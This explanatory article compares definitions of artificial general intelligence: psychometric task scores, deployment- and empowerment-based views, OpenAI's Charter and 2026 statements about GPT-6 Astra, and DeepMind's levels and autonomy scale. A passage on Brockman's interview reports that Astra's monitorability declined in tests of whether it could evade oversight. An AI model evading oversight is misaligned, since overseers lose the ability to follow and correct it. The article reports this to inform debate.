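# Defining artificial general intelligence by its deployment and by what it lets one person do

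## What does artificial general intelligence mean, and what kinds of definition are there?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability comparable to a human's. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one kind of job. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that would equal or beat people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Beyond that rough agreement, people use the term for quite different things. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, both suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, test or threshold.

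Most definitions are task-based, meaning that a system is AGI when it performs a stated range of tasks at a stated human level. Under a deployment-based definition, whether a system is AGI depends on how widely people use it and for what, or on the results of that use. Under an empowerment-based definition, it depends on how much more a person can accomplish with the system than without it.

### Origin of the term

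The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. His definition, which METR quotes, covers AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition therefore included a practical condition as well as a cognitive one from the beginning.

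Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the people who made the term popular arrived at it independently. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, a group of researchers set out in 2001 to write a book about machines with the full range of human intelligence. People were by then calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", so the group wanted another name. They rejected "real AI" and disliked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" on a mailing list. The group settled on it in 2002, and it became the title of the book and then of a conference series. Around 2005, Gubrud told them in an online discussion that he had used the phrase eight years earlier. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already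 have AGI?*, credits the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel and dates it to about 2007, which fits the book better than the group's choice of the name.

This community cared about generality rather than human-level ability. Goertzel calls the human level arbitrary in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view AGI arrived years ago, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it was already here. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, also from 2023, uses the same two dimensions but reserves its higher grades for systems that match skilled people.

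OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must run largely without supervision, and they are compared with people on paid work, where others would list mental abilities. Todd interprets the definition to mean that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job, and he judges that nobody has built such a system. The definition doesn't specify whether the systems must already be doing the work or only be able to do it.

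### How a task-based definition works

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. The definition includes no economic criterion. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his more than thirty co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in measuring human intelligence.

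To make artificial general intelligence measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. For over a century, psychologists have given many people large batteries of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together, which suggest a shared underlying ability. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to an appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six physical or sensory ones and built their ten from the rest.

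Each of the ten abilities carries 10 points out of 100, and a score of 100% means AGI. The points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consist of two for deduction, four for induction, two for inferring what other people think, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, earned full marks on deduction, planning and inferring what others think, half marks on induction and nothing on adaptation, for a total of seven.

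| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems without a learned recipe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
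| Long-term memory storage | learning something and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The zero for memory storage matters most to the argument. In a sample test item, the user asks for a balance sheet in the new format discussed earlier in the week, and neither model could carry such an instruction from one session to the next. Developers get around this by feeding a model very long texts or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are.

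The framework describes tasks but has no fixed benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule). Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This protects the score against companies that train their systems on the test questions, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average, because it lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no memory. He replaces it with a family of averages, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and the exponent p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses:

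M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. For scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean (the limit at p = 0) is 50, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 40. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, the figure in the first version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The exact results deserve some caution because the size of that number affects them at the lower end of the range, though it doesn't affect the direction of the change.

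Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe equal weights as one reasonable scheme among several, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. A deeper worry is that a high mark on any single test is weaker evidence of wide ability in a machine than in a human. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test reveals a lot about a person. A model with full marks in mathematics and zero in memory breaks that pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by testing many narrow abilities separately and treating their sample questions as illustrations, which a system could pass without having the ability.

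Newer models have no official score. In August 2026, the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is for a model more than a year old. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to score higher, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it act in steps and keep notes. He doubted that it would reach 100%, and he did not grade it. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that some system scores 95% or more by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay written with Laura Hiscott.

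In the original Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The test no longer reliably distinguishes AI from people. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73% of the time. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that uses a job instead of a battery of tests. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days and keeps it secret beforehand. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a browser and video-call software. The subject might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take real calls, with feedback along the way. The AI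 passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

The secrecy stops developers from tuning a system to published questions, and an assignment over several days would quickly expose the memory gap. But the result depends heavily on the judge. Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must master, and an AI that is excellent at call-centre work might be hopeless at project management. Although his test resembles employment, it measures the machine by itself, much as the psychometric battery does, and leaves out how much a person could do with it.

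### Four choices behind every definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only where performance on tasks was the sole measure. It failed under graded levels of capability, under the psychometric profile and under François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. It does show that people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because each definition has settings that its author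 may never have written down. Four of these settings account for most of the disagreement.

The most basic difference between definitions of artificial general intelligence is whether they measure capability, use or effect. Capability is what a system can do in a test under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Use is what people have it do, and it grows through diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary life and work. Effect is what results from that use. METR lists two definitions by effect, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in the world economy. Hendrycks and colleagues define it strictly by capability. They write that their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that the score does not directly predict automation or diffusion.

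A definition also has to specify whose performance counts, the machine's or that of a person using it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster, so he gets more done. That may disappoint someone judging the machine alone, but the extra work is what matters when judging Goertzel with the machine. This gain is called uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what the same kind of person achieves without it.

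Definitions also differ in the baseline they compare AI against. Todd argues that random people are a poor choice because employers hire specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, and Ng chose a skilled professional. A reader of Todd's essay remarked that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with mathematical software, so "human level" depends on which tools the human may use. For uplift, the baseline depends on whether the person in the comparison works with no tools, last year's software or last year's AI.

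Finally, definitions differ on whether the system must work on its own. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, as one of five dimensions on which AI systems differ by degree. The Charter's definition requires a high degree of autonomy, the psychometric battery does not score it separately, and an empowerment-based definition does not require it. This choice reflects the difference between automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, and augmentation, where AI helps a person who stays in charge. Todd uses this distinction to draw the line for AGI, arguing that an AI with narrower abilities than a human's remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything acts more like an addition to the workforce. In practice automation and augmentation mix, since software that completely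 automates a task can augment the person whose job included it.

### One bookkeeper, several verdicts

Suppose a bookkeeper does the accounts for ten small firms. She buys an AI system that enters the invoices, matches them to bank payments and drafts the monthly statements. She still sets up new clients, sorts out the entries that make no sense, checks the drafts and signs them. In the same working hours she can now serve thirty firms. The AI has automated most of the entries and augmented the bookkeeper. Suppose too that the system has roughly GPT-5's profile of abilities.

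| Definition | What it measures | Whose performance | Baseline | Must it work alone? | Is her AI an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | capability | the AI's | a well-educated adult | no separate test | No, it stores no lasting memories |
| OpenAI's Charter | superiority at paid work | the AI's | humans at most valuable work | yes | No, it covers part of one occupation, under supervision |
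| Ng | capability in a work trial | the AI's | a skilled professional | yes, for the trial | Depends on the assignment |
| Deployment-based | use | the AI's, in ordinary hands | a stated level of use | not necessarily | Perhaps, if most bookkeepers and many other workers use it this way |
| Empowerment-based | one person's gain | the bookkeeper's, with the AI | the same bookkeeper without it | no | Yes, if a threefold gain in one trade is enough |

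The definition in the last row is the most generous and the easiest to attack. A narrow program that only matched invoices might also triple her output, but nobody would call it general. A defender of the empowerment-based view can answer by requiring large gains across many kinds of work, which brings back the breadth requirement of the task-based definitions. The size of the gain is also disputable. If ordinary accounting software would have let her handle twenty firms, the AI deserves credit for only a 50% gain over that, and the older software accounts for the rest of the threefold increase.

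Small changes to the story can make the system fit one definition better and another worse. If the AI improves until it handles the odd entries and the sign-off by itself, and the thirty firms stop paying the bookkeeper, the system is closer to the Charter's definition and more likely to pass Ng's trial. But the bookkeeper no longer gains anything, and any empowerment now belongs to the owners of the thirty firms, who get their accounts done for less. If the improved system instead goes unused because no insurer will cover its mistakes, its capability is the same, but it does not count at all under a deployment-based definition.

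## Who describes AGI by what each person can do with it?

Leaders of the large AI companies now often describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what it will let individual people do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, did so repeatedly in 2026. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written in the same way about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. They were mostly explaining what they want AGI to be for, and sometimes selling a product. None of them proposed in these statements that a system becomes AGI once people gain enough from using it.

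A statement is a definition of AGI if a reader could use it to decide whether a given system is AGI. A statement of purpose takes AGI for granted and describes what its makers hope to achieve with it. Marketing applies the word to something a company sells. A single sentence can be more than one of these.

### Statements from 2025

*Superagency* (2025), which LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI backer Reid Hoffman wrote with Greg Beato, is about what individuals gain from AI. Hoffman uses the title word for what happens when large numbers of people gain abilities from AI at the same time, so that even those who rarely use it benefit. For example, a patient is better off if their doctor diagnoses better with AI, even if the patient never uses it. Hoffman uses the term to describe the society he hopes for, not to decide which systems count as AGI.

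In a short July 2025 essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. By contrast, he said, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. He gave no test for superintelligence and wrote only that it was now in sight. He also predicted that glasses that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears would become people's main computers. Meta sells such glasses, so the essay was also marketing.

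Altman came closest to a real definition, though it was a definition of superintelligence. In a December 2025 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology podcast, he suggested that a system would be superintelligent if it could do a few very demanding jobs better than any person, even one using AI. His examples were president of the United States, head of a major company and director of a very large scientific laboratory. He compared this to chess, where a human working with a computer played better than the computer alone for a while, but later the human only made it play worse.

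Altman's proposal is unusual in its baseline, because the system has to beat a person who has AI help. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example can handle ten firms alone and thirty with a new version of her AI, and that the new version can handle forty on its own. An empowerment-based definition would measure her threefold gain from the AI. Even though she gains that much, the system would pass a test like Altman's in bookkeeping, because it does better without her. Altman does consider what people can do with AI, but he doesn't make their gain the measure of the system.

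### What OpenAI's leaders wrote and said in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI renamed its product division AGI Deployment. A division can only deploy AGI that exists, or soon will, by some other test, so the name doesn't make deployment part of what counts as AGI. The division is responsible for products such as ChatGPT, so the name is best understood as marketing that also hints at the company's ambitions.

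Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles*, dated 26 April, that OpenAI wants "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He contrasts this with a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Under empowerment, the second of his five principles, he writes that users should be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with OpenAI's services. Someone could turn that into a test by recording what users accomplish and what it is worth, but Altman names no baseline or amount.

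A later passage makes it clearer that Altman was stating a purpose. He writes that OpenAI may at times have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. This treats empowerment as a goal that a company can trade against another. If empowerment were part of what made a system AGI, restricting access to a model for safety reasons would make it less of an AGI, and nothing in the principles suggests that Altman believes this.

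Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 8 June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural American towns in the 1920s, which lengthened the day and took over some of the hardest housework. They conclude that "The point is what people can do with it." They list modest uses, such as understanding a medical bill or caring for an ageing parent, alongside starting a business and making a scientific discovery. One of their three main goals is to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

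That phrase is the closest OpenAI has come to the language of an empowerment-based definition, but it doesn't define AGI, because handing out personal AGIs requires already knowing which systems are AGIs. The comparison with electricity supports this reading, since engineers could say what electricity was before any town had it, and power lines changed only how many people benefited. The phrase states a purpose, but it is also a sales pitch, because "personal AGI" is an attractive name for a subscription.

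In August Altman named something like a test for AGI, the ability to invent new things in a way that matters. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, interviewed him and other OpenAI leaders for TIME. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the interview, Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, said it was about 80% of the way there. Infobae notes that this was an internal estimate, since no scale for such a percentage exists. Altman expected Astra, then unreleased, to be the first OpenAI model with the ability to invent, which he said is especially close to what he means by AGI. TIME watched a demonstration in which 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, solved the parts and assembled a possible proof.

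People will use a model like that to make discoveries, but the ability Altman singled out belongs to the model. A laboratory could test for it without measuring whether any user had become more capable, so his remark is an informal capability definition. He soon moved away from it. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that shortly before Astra's launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" a poorly defined term and that he had been going to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

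OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Accounts of how much he claimed differ:

- Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.
- The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, was more definite and had him telling reporters that Astra qualifies.
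- Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* from a report in The New Stack.

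In remarks quoted by Formosa Deportiva, Brockman said that the models are solving mathematics problems that had been open for a hundred years, and that people can also use them to speed up the economy and in their personal lives. From this he concluded that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he also linked the new era to computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person would. His judgement therefore drew on both what individuals can do with the model and what the model can do in mathematics. But he set no threshold for either, so two people who shared his reasons could reach opposite conclusions about Astra.

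Brockman used the term just as loosely in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also used the term for a product, saying that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI" that people use at work and at home.

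Brockman acknowledged in that interview that, although a billion people use ChatGPT, it isn't clear whether they benefit directly from more intelligent models if they use chat only as a substitute for a search engine. All of these users have received the same improvement under a capability definition of AGI, but many may have gained almost nothing under an empowerment-based one, because they ask the same questions as before.

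Altman makes his most concrete claim about individual gain in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*, an interview about what Astra means for small businesses. He said that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". He gave the example of a man who used GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to make software for a tiny corner of an industry and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month, which would bring in about $25,000 a month if each of them paid that. Altman said that the same software would have cost millions of dollars with hired engineers, but that figure is his own estimate, and he offered the story as an anecdote.

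Axios objected that AI is a real unlock for only "a very small percentage of people", those who generate ideas or solve problems and are in a position to act on them. It also reported that Americans founded over 3 million businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for those months since the Census Bureau's data begin in 2005. That sounds like support for Altman, but the boom started during the COVID pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, so the total can't show how much AI contributed. (Axios has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which it disclosed in the article.)

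### Conflict with the Charter

Journalists still cite the definition in the 2018 Charter as OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* and Business Standard both present it alongside Brockman's remarks. The 2026 statements differ from it on four points.

| Point | The Charter | OpenAI's 2026 statements | Can both hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The system is highly autonomous | People set the direction and keep control | Yes, if people choose the tasks and the system carries them out alone |
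| Comparison | The system against humans | A person with AI against what that person could do before | Yes, though passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other |
| Range | Most economically valuable work | Whatever each person chooses to do | Partly, since learning a skill or caring for a parent is often unpaid |
| Reach | No requirement | Everyone on Earth | Yes, if reach is a goal for after AGI exists |

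Independence is the hardest of these to reconcile. Altman and Pachocki write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and call such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. They expect people to keep setting direction and deciding what is worth doing. Brockman told Stratechery that people matter for more than the tasks they can do, and that OpenAI thinks people should maintain oversight and control forever. It is odd for a company with these views to aim for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work.

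The two positions fit together if autonomy means carrying out a task without help and control means choosing the task. Business Standard interprets the Charter this way, as requiring that a system work without a human directing every action. At the launch, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, similarly said she expected Astra's users to delegate much more complex work and to direct it "at a much higher level" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

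Brockman gave Stratechery an example from the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's own computer chip. About a month before a deadline, an OpenAI model had found a set of improvements, and the engineers could either spend the month studying them or let the model look for more. They let it continue and read its work only afterwards, because they had written the hardware design so that they could verify it and knew the changes were correct. The people chose the goal and built the checks, which is human direction in the sense of the June plan, but for a month they didn't understand every detail of their own chip. This was reasonable because they could reliably verify the result. Someone who delegates a business strategy or a legal dispute has no comparable check, and would have to either follow the work more closely or accept more risk.

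Brockman had said that some of the instructions OpenAI wrote to show its models the right way of doing things now make Astra perform worse. The interviewer asked whether AI systems would end up uncontrollable if developers keep removing such rules. Brockman replied that OpenAI sets standards for safety, security and alignment as well as for capability, and wants to advance them together. He also saw a route to better monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow what a model is doing and why. But at the launch OpenAI acknowledged that monitorability had declined with Astra in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and Axios reported that the company called this decline serious. The two positions are logically consistent because choosing tasks is different from carrying them out. Whether OpenAI can keep them consistent in practice depends on oversight, including this kind of monitoring.

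The June plan contains both ideas of AGI. Altman and Pachocki list building an automated AI researcher as a goal alongside personal AGI for everyone. They argue that making AI safe is a hard research problem, and that human researchers will need AI systems working with them to solve it quickly enough. They believe AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, together with its staff.

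OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, while people still set the priorities. The figure measures effort, so it doesn't show what share of the results came from the agents. An automated researcher would be much like the Charter's AGI, but limited to one occupation. Most people would benefit from it only indirectly, through better models or new discoveries. OpenAI is therefore still working towards something like the Charter's AGI inside the company while promising the public a more personal one.

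### Does the change suit a company that sells access?

Siegler, a technology columnist, finds the announcement flippant and thinks Brockman used AGI as the marketing term it has become. He thinks OpenAI did much to overload the word, partly through the old Microsoft clause. He also expected Brockman's quotation to dominate the headlines and suggest that the world was about to change overnight. *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, an article in the Swiss newspaper Blick, criticises the move away from a measurable threshold as convenient, because nobody can refute a feeling. Altman's own remark about an irrelevant marketing term makes these criticisms harder to dismiss.

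Describing AGI by what each person can do with it has a commercial advantage. Axios noted that polls show most Americans think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and that Altman is trying to sell AI amid a massive backlash. A company that promises systems better than people at most paid work gives many voters and customers a reason to fear for their jobs, while one that promises each of them a personal AGI makes everyone on Earth a potential beneficiary and customer. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI describes subscriptions and usage-based prices that "let customers spend more as they find more value". The company therefore earns more when people find more to do with its models, so language about individual gain describes how it makes money as well as its ideals.

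OpenAI's leaders give other reasons for wanting broad access, the main one being political. Altman argues in *Our principles* that power should be decentralised, and Brockman told Stratechery that it is important not to lock up advanced capabilities in a few laboratories.

Another reason is that society needs time to adjust. OpenAI releases each level of capability and learns from what happens before going further, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model that the company hesitated to release in full because it feared the effects. He now thinks that fear was misplaced. Brockman added a technical reason in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz. He said that OpenAI has moved beyond testing on benchmarks and now has to see how people use the technology in real work to develop it further.

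These reasons are plausible, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in getting its product to as many people as possible, so it is hard to learn its motives from its statements. Decisions in which its stated reasons conflict with that interest are better evidence. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, and it limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Both decisions reduced what ordinary customers could do with Astra, and presumably what they would pay for it, at least in the short run. They fit the trade-off between empowerment and resilience that Altman had described in April.

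OpenAI has been less successful so far in delivering the promised universal access. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI should be available to everyone to use as much as they need. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Forlini reports that the limited first release of Astra was also meant to give OpenAI time to expand its capacity, because the model is so large. Selected organisations got access first, and ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and developers who build on OpenAI's models were next in line. The company announced no date for free users of ChatGPT.

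## Should a definition count what a system could do or how it is used?

OpenAI's staged release of Astra is irrelevant to whether the model is AGI under a capability-based definition, but it might settle the question under a deployment-based one. This is because a model that few people can use produces few results. Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued for leaving deployment out of the definition. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that deployment determines most of what people care about in AGI, but they don't want to make it the test and would give up the search for an AGI threshold.

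### The case for potential

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles that any definition should follow. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier, is one of the eight authors. The principles are:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** What a system can accomplish matters, and it need not think like a human or be conscious.
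2. **Generality and performance.** A system has to handle a wide range of tasks and do them well.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are essential, but a robot body is optional.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** Showing that a system can do the tasks at the required level is enough, even if nobody uses it for them.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should consist of real tasks that people value, for artistic or social reasons as well as economic ones.
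6. **The path, not a single endpoint.** Several grades of AGI are more useful than one finishing line.

Their grades for general systems are emerging, competent, expert, exceptional (called "virtuoso" in the paper's first version) and superhuman. A competent AGI at least matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an expert AGI matches the 90th percentile and an exceptional one the 99th. In September 2023 they graded ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging, and they thought "competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven.

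The fourth principle depends on the difference between a system that has replaced workers, which must have been deployed, and one that could replace them. Morris and colleagues argue that if a definition requires actual replacement, then legal, social, ethical and safety obstacles help decide whether a system is AGI. A system could fail to qualify because of a court ruling on liability, because patients insist on a human doctor, or because its developer holds it back as too dangerous, though none of these would change the system itself. The same software could also be AGI in a country with loose rules but not in its stricter neighbour. Morris and colleagues make a similar complaint about OpenAI's Charter, since a system has to be in use before it produces economic value.

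This argument may not persuade someone who cares about AGI because of its effects, since liability rules and patients' preferences influence those effects. Morris and colleagues have another reason that should persuade even this reader. They lean towards testing AI for dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, and a definition based on potential lets testers do so in an isolated environment. If the definition required deployment, nobody could establish that a dangerous system was AGI without first releasing it.

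The principle is hard to apply because potential depends on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues take DALL-E 2, an image generator, as their example. They estimate that it performs at expert level, since its pictures are better than most people could draw. In practice it may be only competent, because most users can't write the instructions that get the best out of it, and skilled users sell such instructions online. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. Testers therefore have to watch ordinary people use a system before they can say what it is capable of, which brings them part of the way towards a deployment-based view. The two views still differ over permission and take-up, because under the fourth principle a system that ordinary people could use well is AGI even if the law forbids them to use it or they don't want to.

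Google researchers have since continued to focus on what a system could do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents a cognitive framework as the next step after the levels, and argues that people both underestimate and overhype today's tools because they lack good measurements.

### Autonomy on a scale of its own

Morris and colleagues do not count deployment when they grade a system, but their framework covers it with a separate scale for how people and AI divide the work.

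| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability that makes it likely to work | Example of a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | the person does everything | sketching on paper | none needed | none |
| 1. Tool | the person controls the task and automates small parts | a grammar checker | competent narrow AI | loss of skills |
| 2. Consultant | the AI does substantial work when asked | summarising documents | expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | too much trust |
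| 3. Collaborator | person and AI coordinate as equals | training with a chess program | expert narrow AI or competent AGI | emotional attachment to AI characters |
| 4. Expert | the AI leads and the person guides it | scientific discovery | expert AGI | mass loss of jobs |
| 5. Agent | the AI works by itself | an unsupervised personal assistant | exceptional AGI or superintelligence | misalignment, concentration of power |

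In their terms, a higher grade of AGI "unlocks" a level of autonomy without requiring it. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners and driving examiners will still need cars that people drive. Similarly, people might build an AGI and use it only as a consultant, or let it work alone in some settings but not others. Risk therefore depends on the interface, the task and the user as well as on the model.

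For Lassiter and Bent, by contrast, autonomy is a capacity of the agent. Both uses of the word are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite descriptions of the same system. A model that could run a warehouse unaided but must ask a manager before every order has high autonomy as a capacity and low autonomy in how it is used.

The capability column is the weakest part of the scale because it contains the authors' predictions and no experimental results. In 2023 they described fully autonomous agents as not yet unlocked. Companies have since put many AI agents to work without first having the models graded as exceptional. Most of these agents probably belong below level 5, since people still set their tasks and check their results, but the scale doesn't specify exactly how much checking moves a system down a level.

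### Narayanan and Kapoor against the threshold

On 1 May 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's new model o3 a kind of AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety (*AGI is not a milestone*, reprinted in Machine Learning Times, 2025). They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have an effect. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which clearly worked and affected the war at once.

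A general capability would change industries slowly, because somebody first has to turn it into a product, train people to use it, reorganise the work around it and settle the legal questions. This process, called diffusion, took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. How a system affects the world therefore depends heavily on decisions that people make after its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and goes on to things like ordering materials and directing experiments. A laboratory can test whether a model proves theorems, but whether the model can order materials depends on someone giving it an account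 and a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep this kind of power small however capable the models become.

They reject a deployment-based definition, even though effects come from deployment. They argue that a definition by impact describes the state of the world, so nobody can check it when a system is released. The answer becomes available only after the technology has spread, which is too late to help anyone prepare. A definition by capability can be checked on release, but people care about AGI because of its presumed effects, and capability is only weakly linked to those. So anyone who wants the word to mark a transformation could apply it only in retrospect. Aguilera Briones includes a position of this kind in his comparison, one that refuses to give a yes or no, and calls it deflationary.

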